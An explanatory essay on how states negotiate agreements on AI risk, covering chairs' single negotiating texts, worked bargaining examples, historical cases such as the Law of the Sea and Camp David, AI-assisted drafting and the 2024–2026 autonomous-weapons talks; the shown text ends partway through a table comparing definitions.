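# Procedural techniques for reaching international agreement on AI risk

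## How states negotiate, and what they disagree about on AI

Procedural techniques are ways of running a negotiation so that governments that disagree can still settle on one text. They cover who writes the draft, who is in the room, the order in which the parties discuss the issues, and how the chair declares a decision. Diplomats developed many of them in talks on trade, the law of the sea, the ozone layer and weapons. Since the AI Safety Summit of 2023, governments have also been negotiating about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists often sort these risks into misuse, malfunction (including loss of human control) and wider harm to economies and societies. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, began before the summit.

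*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes many initiatives on AI, but no comprehensive and representative framework, and only a few states that take part continuously in the most important initiatives. Companies and campaign groups attend many of these meetings, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and what happens afterwards. Most of what states have produced is soft law, meaning commitments without legal force.

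### The parts of a negotiation

A negotiation begins with a mandate, the decision that sets what a body may produce and by when. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. The panel's *Preliminary Report* describes its mandate as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. A government that wanted the panel to recommend a licensing rule would first have to reopen the mandate. Time limits matter as much as scope. Participants at a July 2026 discussion, summarised in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), noted that the panel has a three-year remit, whereas the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss such findings, has a mandate for only one more meeting.

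The parties then choose a chair, usually a diplomat from one of the delegations, who calls on speakers, proposes how to proceed and announces decisions. All delegations meet in the plenary, the official session, and only the plenary can make decisions. Nearly two hundred delegations are too many to edit text together, so the plenary often sends disputed passages to a smaller drafting group, which works on the wording and reports back.

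Square brackets mark the words that the parties have not agreed. Here is an invented example:

> [Recognising] [Noting concerns about] the risk of catastrophic harm, Parties [shall] [should] test [frontier] [general-purpose] AI systems before release [, with developed countries paying the cost].

A delegation can bracket any text it dislikes, even a phrase that everyone else accepts. The drafting group's job is to remove the brackets by rewording the passage, dropping it, or trading the removal of one bracket for that of another.

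When few or no brackets remain, the chair brings the text to the plenary for adoption. Many bodies adopt by consensus, which means the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted. Consensus is weaker than unanimous support, because a government that dislikes the text may stay silent and read out its reservations afterwards. It also lets any party block the text, but only by objecting in front of the others. The UN talks on autonomous weapons use this rule. Other bodies may vote, as in the divided UN vote on AI of November 2026. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an international conference adopts a treaty text by a two-thirds vote, unless the states there choose another rule by the same majority.

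Adopting a treaty fixes its wording but does not bind any state. A government that signs usually signals that it intends to join, and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty, often after a domestic vote. In the United States, the Senate must approve by a two-thirds vote. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it.

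News reports of countries "signing" something can therefore mean very different things. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal. By then, 24 parties had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration, as Brookings notes, is nonbinding.

### What each party can get without a deal

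A government compares any draft agreement with what it can expect if the talks fail, which negotiation textbooks call its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA). It won't accept anything worse, so a deal is possible only if every party whose consent is needed prefers the deal to its own BATNA.

Suppose two countries, A and B, consider paying jointly to test 20 advanced AI models a year at $5 million each, or $100 million in all. Both believe that without testing there is a 4% chance each year of an accident that the tests would prevent. The accident would cost A $2 billion and B $1.25 billion, so testing is worth $80 million a year to A (4% of $2 billion) and $50 million to B. If the talks fail, neither country tests. Any split in which A pays between $50 million and $80 million, and B pays the rest, therefore leaves both better off than no deal. Within that range their interests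 still conflict, because every dollar A saves is a dollar more for B to pay.

The bargaining range can disappear even if both countries value testing as much as before. Suppose A discovers that its own national laboratory would leave it $45 million a year better off. A will now accept a joint deal only if it gains at least that much, so the most it will contribute falls by $45 million, to $35 million. B will still contribute up to $50 million, so together they will cover at most $85 million of the $100 million bill, and better drafting will not close that gap.

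Something similar affects the real talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that sees its lead as its protection thinks it can do fairly well without an agreement, so it will want a lot in exchange for any rule that might slow it down.

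### Interests, facts and definitions

The invented sentence contains three different disputes. "At the expense of developed countries" raises a dispute about interests, or who pays and who gains. The choice between "recognising" and "noting concerns about" is a dispute about facts, specifically how likely and how near the danger is. The choice between "frontier" and "general-purpose" is a dispute about definitions, or what is to be regulated. It helps a chair to tell these disputes apart, because a remedy for one does little to resolve the others.

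On 29 September 2026, President Trump said he did not want to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on governing AI because it would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. His objection was about interests, so a joint scientific inquiry into accidents would not address it. A better bargain might, by offering compensation, a longer transition, or a concession on another subject that the reluctant government values more. In the example, suppose country C can block the deal and its companies would lose $10 million a year in delayed sales. A and B together gain $30 million from testing after paying for it ($130 million less $100 million), so they can pay C $10 million and still benefit.

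Disputes over facts are harder to settle with payments. If B's scientists put the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 4%, testing is worth only $12.5 million to B. The two countries together will then pay at most $92.5 million, and no way of sharing the cost would be acceptable to both. Evidence that both sides trust might save the programme, as might an agreement whose duties begin only when a stated warning sign appears. A sceptical government may accept such an agreement because it does not expect the sign to appear, and so expects to give up little.

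The central dispute of this kind over AI is whether catastrophic harm is near. Specialists at the July discussion that Brookings summarises disagreed even about how China's policymakers see the question. Some thought that policymakers there would take catastrophic risk seriously only if they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Others thought that recent American actions and model releases might already have begun to change their views. Diplomatic texts have mostly avoided the dispute. The declaration of the 2023 summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also promised "enormous global opportunities", and Natorski finds the same pairing of risk and opportunity in one forum after another. This pairing allows governments with opposite estimates of the danger to sign the same text, but it does not bring their estimates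 closer together.

"Super intelligence", a term Washington itself has promoted, is the best example of why definitions matter. The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers have generally used "superintelligence" for a machine that far outperforms people at almost everything, but the administration uses the term to mean AI in general. A promise to control "super intelligence" might therefore cover software that reads hospital scans, or it might cover nothing yet on the market. The definition also affects what a deal costs. If the wording in the earlier example covered 20 more models, all harmless, the cost would double to $200 million while the benefit stayed at $130 million.

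Two people with identical data can still disagree about which AI systems a definition should cover, so neither money nor research settles the question. Negotiators adopt a working definition that applies only to one text and can be revised, or they attach a list of covered systems that a committee can amend. Sometimes they define nothing and base the rule on an effect, such as an incident that crosses a border.

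Delegates can present one kind of objection as another. A government whose leading company would fall just above the threshold for "frontier", for example, has good reason to call its objection technical. A chair can test this by offering a different threshold that still covers the company. If the government still objects after every technical improvement, its objection was probably about the company.

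### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States opposed strong international rules. On 19 November, at the Shenzhen leaders' meeting of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, Trump said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. His domestic policy was similar. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. American diplomats were therefore unlikely to accept binding obligations in an international agreement.

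In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to work together against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had argued for shared governance rules and technical standards. But China was as keen on growth as the United States. Xi told the APEC leaders that AI and the digital economy were "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider adoption. The World AI Cooperation Organization, his government's main institutional offer, had no Western members and few African ones at its launch. Participants in the discussion that Brookings summarises thought it was more about optics than clear commitments.

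The US and China agreed on a few narrow things and described them loosely. On 24 September, before his Washington summit with Xi, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi used the summit to urge safeguards, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Two days later they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese ministry's account mentions no specific safety mechanism.

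The most concrete item from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who said in a television interview on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne quotes him first on "any military decisions" and then on "major" military actions and operations. The second version is narrower, and a drafting group would have put "major" in brackets to mark it as unsettled. The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the leaders met.

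The European Union has gone furthest in binding law with its AI Act, and in 2026 European standards bodies approved the first of the technical standards meant to support it. The EU also joined Pax Silica in June, along with Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. Brookings reports that many members of that initiative wanted reassurance about continued access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Because the EU relies on others for the most capable models, its position without an agreement is weaker than its legislation might suggest.

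Developing countries negotiate at the UN largely through the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 states that usually acts together with China. In the consultations for the UN dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building (training, infrastructure and access to the technology) first, while nearly every other group taking part ranked safety first. The ranking covers all governments, but it probably reflects the priorities of developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership. This disagreement is one of the easier ones to resolve because it is about interests. Developing countries have little to gain from a safety text that provides no money or access, and adding these could win many of them over.

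On 10 November, AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, published its first general report in five years. The report found that summits, treaties and declarations were appearing piecemeal, and that the declarations had neither legal force nor any effect as norms. It also found that discussion had shifted from safety towards economic gain, and that the United States and China both treated AI as a race they had to win. These findings are taken from Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri.

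AI100 is right that the summit declarations have no legal force, but "no effect as norms" seems too strong. The summits have at least spread a common vocabulary. Chinese AI law, for example, now uses the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the international safety reports. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summits grew in scale and participation through Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026. But AI100 concludes that rules to deal with the risks are possible only if the United States and China cooperate. The specialists at the July discussion similarly expected little of substance from the UN General Assembly unless the two countries first worked together on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident involving a model that anyone can download.

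## Texts drafted by the chair

With a single negotiating text, the chair or an outside mediator writes the whole draft, and the parties criticise it instead of submitting their own. When every delegation can insert its own wording, a draft grows quickly, and brackets appear faster than a drafting group can remove them. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor who described it with William Ury in the handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981). Fisher and Ury said they learned of the idea from Louis Sohn, an international lawyer. Diplomats negotiating the law of the sea were already using it in 1975.

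### The procedure and its logic

The drafter starts by asking each party what it needs and why. A government that opposes mandatory testing of AI models may mainly worry that test reports would leak its companies' secrets, and that worry is easier to address in the text than a flat refusal. The drafter then writes a text that no party has proposed, so no delegation has to defend it or loses face when it changes.

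Next the drafter shows the draft to the parties and asks what is wrong with it. In *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a handout for practitioners, the parties only criticize the draft, explaining how and why the current version is unacceptable to them. A government can do this at little risk, and its criticism helps the drafter understand its interests, whereas accepting a clause is a concession it cannot easily take back. The drafter revises the text and asks again until no further change seems to help. The parties don't have to decide until then, and they accept or reject the text as a whole. By that point each government is comparing a finished draft with having no agreement, rather than with the treaty it would have written itself.

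The same idea can be written as a formal rule. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of the current draft x to party i. The drafter replaces x with a new draft x′ only if uᵢ(x′) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every party i, so that nobody's value falls. In *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019), a study inspired by Wi-Fi channel assignment, some of the software negotiators use this test, accepting any proposal worth at least as much to them as the last one that everyone accepted. A human drafter cannot see these values and has to infer them from the parties' complaints.

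Suppose three governments are negotiating an AI agreement with four possible clauses. A is home to large AI companies, B imports most of its AI and regulates it strictly, and C is a developing country. The table shows how many points each clause would add to or subtract from each party's score. An agreement with no clauses is worth zero to everyone, the same as no agreement.

| Clause | A | B | C |
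|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid reporting of incidents | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Confidential handling of reports | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Mandatory testing before release | −3 | +6 | −1 |
| Fund for testing in poorer countries | +4 | −4 | +8 |

A gains from the fund because it would buy services from A's companies, while B would pay for most of it. The chair's first draft is an empty statement of goodwill. Adding incident reporting raises the scores of A, B and C from zero to 1, 3 and 2. Then adding confidentiality raises them to 5, 4 and 2. The second change passes because it leaves C no worse off.

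The draft then stalls, because any single change would leave at least one government worse off. Adding mandatory testing would cut A's score to 2 and C's to 1, adding the fund would cut B's to 0, and removing either existing clause would also hurt someone. Yet if the chair added testing and the fund together, the scores would rise to 6, 6 and 9. The governments might well sign the stalled draft, since it is better for them than no agreement, and never learn that adding both clauses would have raised their combined score by 10 points.

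A chair can break a deadlock by proposing two clauses as a package. The number of possible pairs grows from six with four clauses to 4,950 with 100, and some good packages need more than two changes. A chair who does not know what each government values is unlikely to find a good package.

### Stubbornness in computer experiments

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated the procedure on a larger scale. Two software agents negotiated a contract of 100 clauses, each either included or left out. How much an agent valued a clause depended on which others were included, much as mandatory testing is worth little without laboratories to do it. A program drew these values at random. The mediator started from a random contract, changed one clause at a time and asked both agents to accept or reject the result. If either rejected it, the mediator went back to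 the last version both had accepted.

Some of the agents were stubborn and accepted only versions that were better for them than the last agreed one. Others were flexible and accepted a loss of ΔU points with probability e^(−ΔU/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the talks go on. A flexible agent accepts a one-point loss about 61% of the time when T is 2, and about 14% of the time when T is 0.5. Flexible agents can therefore accept a few worse drafts early on to reach a much better one.

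Stubborn agents reached 98% of the best possible joint value when clauses did not affect one another, but only about 87% when they did. Two flexible agents reached 98% with interacting clauses. The individual scores, shown in the table, are less encouraging. Each is a percentage of the best result that agent could have achieved, with the first agent's score listed first.

| | Second agent stubborn | Second agent flexible |
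|---|---|---|
| First agent stubborn | 73 / 74 | 99 / 51 |
| First agent flexible | 51 / 99 | 84 / 84 |

An agent does better by being stubborn, whatever the other agent does. It gets 99 instead of 84 against a flexible opponent, and 73 instead of 51 against a stubborn one. But if both are stubborn, they get 73 and 74, when they could have had 84 each by being flexible. An agent could start out flexible and become stubborn if the other side turned out to be stubborn, but the difference between stubborn and flexible behaviour became clear only after several hundred proposals, and the first hundred had already settled 40% to 60% of the final joint value.

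Klein and colleagues solved the problem by letting the agents stay stubborn while the mediator sometimes kept working from a version that one or both of them had rejected. The agents also marked each vote as strong or weak. Joint value rose to about 99% of the optimum, until one agent began marking all its votes strong. The exaggerator then scored 93 and its honest opponent 66. A cap on strong votes failed because an exaggerator could save them for the end. A running tally succeeded by keeping either side from getting more than three ahead in changes adopted over the other's objection. Under that rule, an honest agent scored 81 against an exaggerator's 78.

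Good chairs keep a similar tally in their heads when they judge whose turn it is to give way. A chair cannot, however, circulate 800 drafts, which is about how many proposals the simulation's flexible agents needed to settle, although a chair also chooses changes more thoughtfully than a random program. In *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization*, the last version that everyone accepted becomes the agreement when time runs out, whereas treaty talks that run out of time usually end without an agreement.

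### The Law of the Sea, 1975 to 1982

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in December 1973 without a draft treaty to work from. About 150 states had to settle how far from shore a coastal state's control extended, whether warships could pass freely through straits, and who could mine the deep seabed. The first long session, in Caracas in 1974, produced little more than a list of competing wordings. In April 1975 the conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chair of each of the three main committees to write a single text covering that committee's subjects.

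The chairs delivered their texts in the last days of the session, in May. Amerasinghe described them as an informal basis for negotiation that did not commit any delegation or represent an accepted compromise. Governments then had months to study them at home. The text on coastal waters gave coastal states a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and an economic zone of 200. The wider territorial sea would have put more than 100 straits under coastal states' control, so the naval powers got a right of transit through those straits in return. The final convention kept this bargain with few changes.

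When delegates reviewed the texts in 1976, the chair of the committee on coastal waters asked them to speak on an article only if they wanted to change it, and he took silence as support. This saved a lot of time. It also meant that a government had to argue in public and find allies to change anything the chair had written.

The arrangement nearly broke down in 1977, when the conference merged the separate texts into one. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, departed from the wording that a working group under the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen had developed. Elliot Richardson, who led the American delegation, called the result "fundamentally unacceptable". The following year the conference decided that chairs could not revise the text on their own initiative. Any change now had to come out of the negotiations and win widespread and substantial support in the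 plenary, enough to improve the prospects of consensus.

Several more versions followed, and delegates used a computer model of mining costs to help negotiate the financial terms. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, mainly because of the seabed mining rules, and most industrial countries stayed out until a further agreement rewrote those rules in 1994. The convention now has about 170 parties. The procedure worked best on coastal waters, where each side had something the other wanted, but two decades of drafting on seabed mining did not persuade the United States to join.

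### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter hosted Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David, the American presidential retreat. Sadat wanted the return of all of Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had occupied since 1967. Begin wanted to keep Israel's settlements and airfields there, and his government feared another attack across the desert. The two leaders' meetings went so badly that after a few days Carter kept them apart, and the Americans carried drafts between the delegations.

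The American team showed its first draft to the Israelis on 10 September and took a revised version to the Egyptians the next day. Carter wrote the draft on Sinai himself. On 13 September he spent hours going through the wording with one lawyer from each side, Aharon Barak and Osama el-Baz. Fisher and Ury count about 23 drafts in 13 days. Carter asked the two leaders for a decision only at the end.

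The revisions show how a drafter can use criticism. The Israelis objected to a phrase from the preamble of UN Security Council Resolution 242 that ruled out acquiring territory by war. The final text omitted the phrase but attached the whole resolution. Egypt recovered all of Sinai and accepted limits on its forces there, which addressed Israel's concern about an attack. The United States promised to help build two replacement airfields inside Israel. Begin would not order the removal of the settlements himself, so the text left the decision to Israel's parliament, which approved the removal. The two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979.

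The drafting was less successful on the West Bank and Gaza, where the parties agreed on a vague plan for Palestinian self-government. Carter and Begin soon disagreed about the length of the freeze on settlement building that Begin had promised, and the talks meant to settle the details of the plan failed.

Simmons credits the single text with producing a lasting and successful treaty, but Carter could also offer money and military help. When Sadat prepared to leave on 15 September, Carter warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. Camp David is good evidence that the procedure can organise a hard negotiation, but much weaker evidence that it would have worked for a chair with nothing else to offer.

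### The plastics treaty, 2025 to 2026

Chairs at the UN are usually in that weaker position, and the talks on a treaty to end plastic pollution show how badly a chair's text can go. Delegates from 183 states met in Geneva on 5 August 2025, after failing to finish the treaty in Busan the previous December. They disagreed mainly about whether it should cover plastic production or only what happens afterwards. They began with a chair's text from Busan that was entirely in brackets, and worked on it in four groups. According to the *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, the text grew until one group's co-chair called it a "Christmas tree", with brackets even in the titles of articles.

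On 13 August, with two days left, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, closed the groups and circulated his own new draft. It had no articles on production or scope, made measures on plastic products voluntary and dropped the references to chemicals of concern. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 13 August 2025* (2025) records that governments on both sides attacked it that afternoon. The EU said it lacked binding commitments, and Panama wanted a provision on production. But the United States said the draft crossed its red lines too, and Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted a clear scope and definitions. India was almost alone in calling it a "good enough" starting point.

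The next day a small group led by Chile and Japan worked on a package covering production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. Vayas issued a revised draft at 12:48 on the morning of 15 August. Japan complained that it did not adequately reflect the group's results. When Vayas adjourned the session at 9:11, there were four texts and the delegates had not agreed which to use next.

Vayas had consulted governments before he drafted, but he left time for only one round of criticism. His first draft also replaced wording that delegates had written themselves. Delegates negotiating finance had welcomed a text by their group's co-chairs and were ready to go through it line by line. One experienced delegate told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that it was "jarring" to see the chair's version replace it.

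Even a better procedure might not have produced a treaty. About 100 countries want to address the growth of plastic production, and the EU has said it cannot accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production. If they all mean what they say, no chair could draft a treaty acceptable to all of them. Australia said in the closing session that the red lines left "no pathway for agreement". But more careful handling would probably have saved the progress on finance.

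Vayas resigned that October. In February 2026 the delegates elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him, by 92 votes to 53 in a second secret ballot, and Cordano promised that the text would develop without surprises (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 7 February 2026*, 2026). As head of Chile's delegation in Geneva, he had criticised the August draft for its gaps and shortcomings, according to The Guardian.

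Cordano chose almost the opposite method. In his March 2026 roadmap, as summarised by IISD (2026), he planned a reference document that would set out the options without suggesting compromises. He let the heads of delegation review every part of the treaty in Nairobi before he wrote anything, and in August he issued an "Aid to Negotiations". It left out the ideas for compromise that governments had proposed in their meetings, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2026), a campaign group that complained about the closed talks.

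A revised Aid, released by early December, has a new article on scope. Delegates could use its wording to exclude either the production of primary plastics or only production levels from the treaty. Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano was still accused of bias towards fossil fuel producers, by Bjorn Beeler of the International Pollutants Elimination Network, an environmental group, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Cordano answered that a negotiation has to include everybody. A chair can reduce suspicion of bias by holding back compromises but cannot remove it, because the chair still chooses which options to list.

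### What a chair needs, and whose text it is

A chair who drafts a text needs information that the parties hide from one another. In the worked example, the chair can find the package that helps everyone only by knowing that A wants the fund and that B would pay for it in return for testing. If A openly admits wanting the fund, B will demand more in exchange, so A has reason to tell only the chair. Similarly, by Carter's account, Sadat told him privately early in the Camp David talks which points he could eventually concede.

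Governments confide in a chair only if they trust the chair not to pass the information on or exploit it. Carter was hardly neutral, but both leaders needed the United States. A UN chair has no aid to offer and depends far more on a reputation for fairness. Vayas had lost most of that reputation by the start of the Geneva session, because many delegates thought his Busan text had ignored their groups' work. Private consultation also increases suspicion, since nobody can check whether a draft reflects what the parties told the chair. One delegate in Geneva insisted that the new text reflect the views of members and not those of the chair or the secretariat.

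The chair's other main resource is control of timing. Amerasinghe released the first Law of the Sea texts at the end of a session, when governments could read them at leisure and had no immediate decision to make. Vayas released his in the last days of a session that many hoped would finish the treaty. A late draft puts pressure on governments that want a deal, while those that would be happy without one can simply wait.

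Critics complain that a chair can slip personal or national preferences into a text that looks neutral, and the worked example shows how this could happen without anyone breaking the rules. Suppose the chair favours C and makes the fund a quarter larger. Adding this fund and testing to the draft raises the scores of A, B and C from 5, 4 and 2 to 7, 5 and 11. Everyone gains, so the draft passes. B would have scored 6 with the smaller fund, but A and C would both lose from switching to it and would object. Whichever package the chair proposes first therefore has an advantage over the others. Developing countries had a similar fear about a draft by the Danish hosts of the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen.

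Defenders of chairs' texts reply that the texts bind nobody and that any government can refuse the result. The right to refuse protects B from a deal that is worse than no agreement, but not from the larger fund. A better defence is that texts written by the delegations are not neutral either, because they favour governments with enough staff to attend several meetings at once. In Geneva, the African Group had to ask the chair not to schedule two of the four drafting groups at the same time. The most practical remedy seems to be the one that the Law of the Sea conference adopted in 1978, under which the chair keeps drafting but has to show that each change has support in the plenary. How often the parties see the text also matters a lot. The chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons has reissued a rolling text after successive rounds since 2024, which gives governments repeated chances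 to object.

### AI systems as drafters

AI systems can already do part of this work. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. Across all their experiments, they recruited 5,734 people in Britain, put them into small groups and gave them questions about public policy. Each person wrote an opinion in private. A language model then wrote several candidate statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. The members criticised it, the system produced revised statements in the same way, and the members chose between them.

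This is very close to a single negotiating text, with a machine as the drafter. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, although the mediators were lay people, not professionals. Participants' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The team repeated the exercise with a group of 200 chosen to resemble the British population. In an earlier experiment, published in 2022, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some participants' opinions out of the model's input. Those participants were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement, so the drafts depended on what people had written.

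The Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022, and current models write far better, so the 56% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The differences between its users and diplomats matter more. Its users had no instructions from a government, lost nothing if their group failed to agree, and had little reason to misstate their views. A government whose criticisms feed into a drafting system has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, exaggeration brought large gains until the mediator began to keep a tally.

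Prediction could nevertheless help with the stalled draft. A human chair can test only a few packages on the delegations. A system that predicts their reactions could search through thousands and pass the most promising ones to the chair, though it would still need a good way of judging an unfinished deal. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of doing this in games where players made binding commitments through a series of two-party deals. Some of the games were built from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. No method did best in all the games. Looking only at immediate gains suits games in which each commitment brings some progress, but a goal that brings no benefit until all its parts are in place may require players to accept a loss first. The players also knew one another's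 goals exactly, and a chair never knows the delegations' goals that well.

In talks on AI, governments would also have to agree on whose model to use for drafting. American and Chinese delegates could each suspect a model from the other country of favouring its maker's interests, much as delegates suspect human chairs of bias. They might accept a machine's draft more readily if the chair signed it and took responsibility for it, and if each delegation could run its own model on the same inputs and compare the results. But governments would then have to share those inputs with each other, and the most useful ones are the concessions they reveal only to the chair.

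## A chair's text at work: autonomous weapons, 2024 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons tested the use of a chair's text when two of the leading military powers did not want a treaty. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework convention. Its 128 parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they decide to ban or restrict. They have adopted five so far, most recently one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a sixth protocol.

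### A mandate that left legal force open

The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts that any party can attend. In December 2021 they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the group's report (United Nations, 2022). The word "measures" could mean almost anything, including an exchange of advice.

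In November 2023 they gave the group a more definite task. It was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" that every party could accept, but the parties left open what kind of instrument this would be (decision quoted in United Nations, 2025). An element might be a definition, a prohibition or a duty to test a weapon before using it, and the instrument might be a binding protocol or a voluntary code. Governments could therefore regard the elements as the first draft of a treaty or, if they did not want one, as guidelines.

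It was also the group's first three-year mandate, according to a briefing in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The parties wanted a report for their Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026 and asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the group could not.

Putting off the question of legal force let lawyers and officers discuss what a commander needs to know about a weapon without first deciding whether the answer would bind anyone. But it also postponed the parties' main dispute over interests, which they would have to take up again at the Review Conference.

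### Thirty days of meetings

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used the first session of 2024 to hear proposals. At the second, he offered a rolling text that combined them with the group's earlier work. Two years later, he told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the text had helped delegations move from "political positioning" to legal, military and technological questions. His remarks are transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

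The group met formally for ten days each year, split between two sessions, for a total of 30 days. At the usual six hours a day, dividing the time equally would have given each of the 128 parties about 84 minutes over the three years. Much of the work therefore had to happen elsewhere, and In den Bosch held numerous informal consultations between sessions. In an online consultation on 28 January 2026, he explained to observers, who include states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaign groups, the latest changes his team had made. Acheson (2026) reported on that meeting in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*.

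The chair divided the text into "boxes", one for each subject, so that he could revise one without reopening the others. *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, shows how quickly he revised it. He issued a full version in November 2024, reissued the first two boxes on 5 March 2025 and the third the next day, while the delegates were still in session, and issued a new full text in May. On three consecutive days in September, he revised the box on what counts as an autonomous weapon, suggested further changes and circulated more thoughts. Delegates had more than two years to criticise successive versions, whereas those at the plastics talks had a single round.

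Support for the text grew as it changed. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to reach consensus, because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was and how people should control it. Even if the group succeeded, Liu wrote, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

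### From the December text to paragraph 25

By the end of 2025 the text looked almost finished. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, has five parts, which cover the characterisation of the weapons, the general law of war, prohibitions and human control, precautions over a weapon's lifetime, and responsibility. One rule forbids the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The document has only one pair of square brackets, around a phrase that limits the characterisation to the CCW and this text.

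The lack of brackets was a little misleading. According to a sentence at the top, the group had found consensus only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This is a common rule in large negotiations, and it makes early agreement less risky. A government can accept a paragraph on human control before it knows which weapons the paragraph will cover, because it can withdraw its acceptance if the characterisation turns out too wide. But every other government can do the same, so nobody can rely on a paragraph until the whole text is agreed.

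The group kept working on the characterisation until that last week. The final version is paragraph 25 of the report it adopted in September 2026. The table compares the main sentence of that paragraph with the one from December.

| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system consists of | "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
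| What it does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Whether it kills | Nothing in the main sentence; a sub-paragraph keeps systems in even if they can be used without killing | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| The human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

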